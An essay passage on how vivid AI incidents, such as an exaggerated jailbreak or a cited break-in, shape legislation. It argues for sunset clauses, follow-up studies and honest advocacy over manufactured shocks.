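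Kuran and Sunstein accepted that campaigns built on a vivid example can do good, but worried about laws that outlast the mistaken beliefs behind them. They proposed better protecting civil servants from sudden public pressure and creating a scientific database that anyone could consult. Their worry applies to AI because people remember stories better than statistics and are slow to give up false stories. An advocate who exaggerates a jailbreak may win a vote and then lose officials' trust when somebody runs the same test on a weaker model and gets a similar result.

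The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill's exclusion for testing would probably have left that incident out. Even if the bill is good, voters who supported it because of the break-in might not get what they expected. The sponsors could have avoided this by saying that the bill probably wouldn't cover it or by changing the exclusion. A fair test for any advocate is whether the proposal would have made a difference to the event they cite, and whether they would still want it if the event turned out to be minor.

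Creating or prolonging a shock is much harder to defend. Kramer said he wanted to alert the country to AI, but he deceived thousands of voters to do it. A campaigner who believes that only a disaster will persuade Congress has a motive to keep a flaw secret until the week of a vote, or to publish a working method because it will frighten more people. Either choice advances an argument by putting strangers at risk without their consent.

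Lawmakers who act on a single event can limit the damage from a mistake by giving the measure an end date and ordering a study of how common the danger is. They would have to vote again after the study was finished. The organized groups that Birkland describes would still have an advantage in that vote, but they would have to argue from better evidence than one memorable case.
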